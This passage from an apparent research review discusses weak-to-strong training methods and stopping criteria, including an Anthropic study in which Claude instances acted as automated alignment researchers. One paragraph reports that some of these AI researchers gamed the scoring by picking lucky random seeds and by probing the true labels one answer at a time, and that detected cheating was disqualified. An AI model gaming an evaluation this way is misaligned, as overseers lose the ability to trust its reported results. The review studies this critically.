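Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a much broader search for weak-to-strong methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings for five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base was the student. The main task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

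Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The best automated method reached 0.97. When the researchers applied it to two other tasks, it reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second method they tried reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse in coding.

The full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gives details of five methods. None relies mainly on stopping early, but three use related ideas:

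- One method (PGR 0.68) trains for two epochs on the half of the examples that the supervisor labeled most confidently. It then trains for three epochs on all the data at half the learning rate, to preserve what the student learned first.
- Another (0.62) tracks how much the loss on each example falls during a trial run. It treats labels that the student hardly learned as probable noise and gives them less influence. This would not remove a mistake that is easy to learn.
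- A third (0.78) combines the weak labels with the pretrained student's own predictions, and relies more on those predictions where the supervisor seems unreliable. This restrains the student's behavior without limiting its weights.

Anthropic tried the third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the pretrained model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would help. Staying close to a pretrained model's predictions can improve a student only where those predictions contain useful information.

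The 0.97 also depended on true labels. The automated researchers could not see the labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge turned the test set into a validation set. Some exploited this by picking lucky random seeds, or by changing one answer at a time to work out its true label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but even without cheating, the automated researchers selected methods by their true scores, much as ground-truth stopping selects checkpoints. The results in mathematics and coding are better evidence that the methods work, though Wen and colleagues allowed some retuning for those tasks.

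### Finding a stopping point without true labels

Of these studies, only those by Burns and colleagues and by EleutherAI report using weak labels to decide when to stop training, and only Burns and colleagues measured the benefit. They gained about 5 points of PGR, much less than the gains from the best filters, though the tasks and models differed.

High agreement with the supervisor could be a warning sign that the student is copying its mistakes. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and the student agrees with it 90% of the time, at least 20% of the student's answers must be copied mistakes. Oh and colleagues prove that, in their model with abundant data, there is a stopping time at which the student fits every correct training label and none of the wrong ones. Its agreement with the training labels then equals the supervisor's accuracy. But a poor student can agree equally often, so agreement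 alone can't identify a good checkpoint. Using it also requires an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy, which normally takes some true labels.

A small set of true labels would allow a more direct test. Suppose one checkpoint is 3 points more accurate than another, and on 10% of questions, exactly one of them is right. With 100 labeled questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the test could easily pick the wrong checkpoint. With 1,000, it is about 1 point, and the test would usually pick the right one. But a developer with 1,000 true labels could also train on some of them, so ground-truth stopping would need to be compared with that use.

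A developer could instead choose a stopping time on similar tasks with true labels and apply it to a task without them. The trust networks show that information about a supervisor's mistakes can carry over between datasets with the same format. A stopping time may carry over less well, because it depends on how quickly the student learns both the task and the mistakes. None of these studies tested this approach.
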